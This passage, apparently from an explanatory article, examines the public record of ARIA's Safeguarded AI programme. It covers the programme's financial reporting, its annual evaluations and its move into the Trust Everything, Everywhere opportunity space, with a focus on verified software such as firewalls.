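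The published record for Safeguarded AI is fairly good. Ammann's thesis has a version number, a date and a permanent identifier, and it links to the thesis it replaced, so anyone can compare the two. ARIA has published its calls for proposals, a list of funded projects and Dalrymple's reasons for dropping the Machine Learning award. ARIA's *All Insights* lists dated articles about its programmes, including one from October 2026 on whether AI can help prove that software is secure. The cybersecurity teams' specifications and proofs will be the most useful evidence, because outside experts can check them without relying on ARIA.

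The financial data are less helpful for judging a single programme. ARIA publishes quarterly data on contracts, transactions and planned purchases on its *Reporting and policies* page. In one list, ARIA (2025) labelled a £1m, 3.5-month Safeguarded AI competition as the second phase of Machine Learning, but those figures belong to the first phase. The second phase was worth £18m, so a reader who relied on the list alone would have got its value wrong.

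ARIA's objectives for 2025–26 were to open calls for new programmes, set up better ways of managing existing ones, and run the agency well as it grew. These are sensible for a young organisation, but they do not fill the gap either, because an agency could meet all three without producing any useful discoveries.

During that year ARIA also introduced an annual evaluation of each programme, which it uses to decide where to invest. A public version for Safeguarded AI would help outsiders more than any of the financial data, especially if it listed every target since 2024 and whether the teams met, missed or dropped it. ARIA has been very open before. Gur said it published even the proposals and contracts for its programme on cooling the climate, which worried many members of the public.

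### From mathematics to trust

In August 2026 ARIA replaced its 14 opportunity spaces with seven, as Fisher said in remarks quoted by The Sociable. Safeguarded AI moved from Mathematics for Safe AI to Trust Everything, Everywhere. Fisher wrote that each new space focuses on a desired end state rather than a discipline or technique, and that existing programmes would continue as planned.

The move therefore did not change the programme's aims, which Ammann had rewritten three months earlier, but the new name fits them better. "Mathematics for Safe AI" named a method and the thing it was meant to make safe, whereas the programme now uses AI to verify firewalls, encryption and other systems, many of which contain no AI. ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* describes the new space's purpose as finding the scientific, technological and institutional building blocks that let people and machines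 thrive together. This easily covers verified software, but it does not mention the danger that very powerful AI might cause a catastrophe, which led Dalrymple to propose the programme.

Newer ARIA projects in related areas could be useful to the programme. Alex Obadia, who first defined the Trust space, directs a programme called Scaling Trust, which aims to let AI agents negotiate and verify things with each other securely. ARIA's *Opportunity seeds* describes 11 small projects on checking physical objects, including one on whether a critical component could carry hidden markers that prove where it came from. A proof about a water company's firewall assumes that the firewall's chips are the ones the manufacturer designed, and such markers could help the company check that assumption.

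The disadvantage is that trust is a much vaguer goal than a safety guarantee. Almost any improvement in security makes some system more trustworthy, so nearly any result could seem to fit the new space. A claim that the programme had increased trust would mean more if ARIA specified beforehand who would trust which system and what they would then do differently. For example, a regulator that had refused to let a water company connect its pumps to the internet might change its decision because of a proof.
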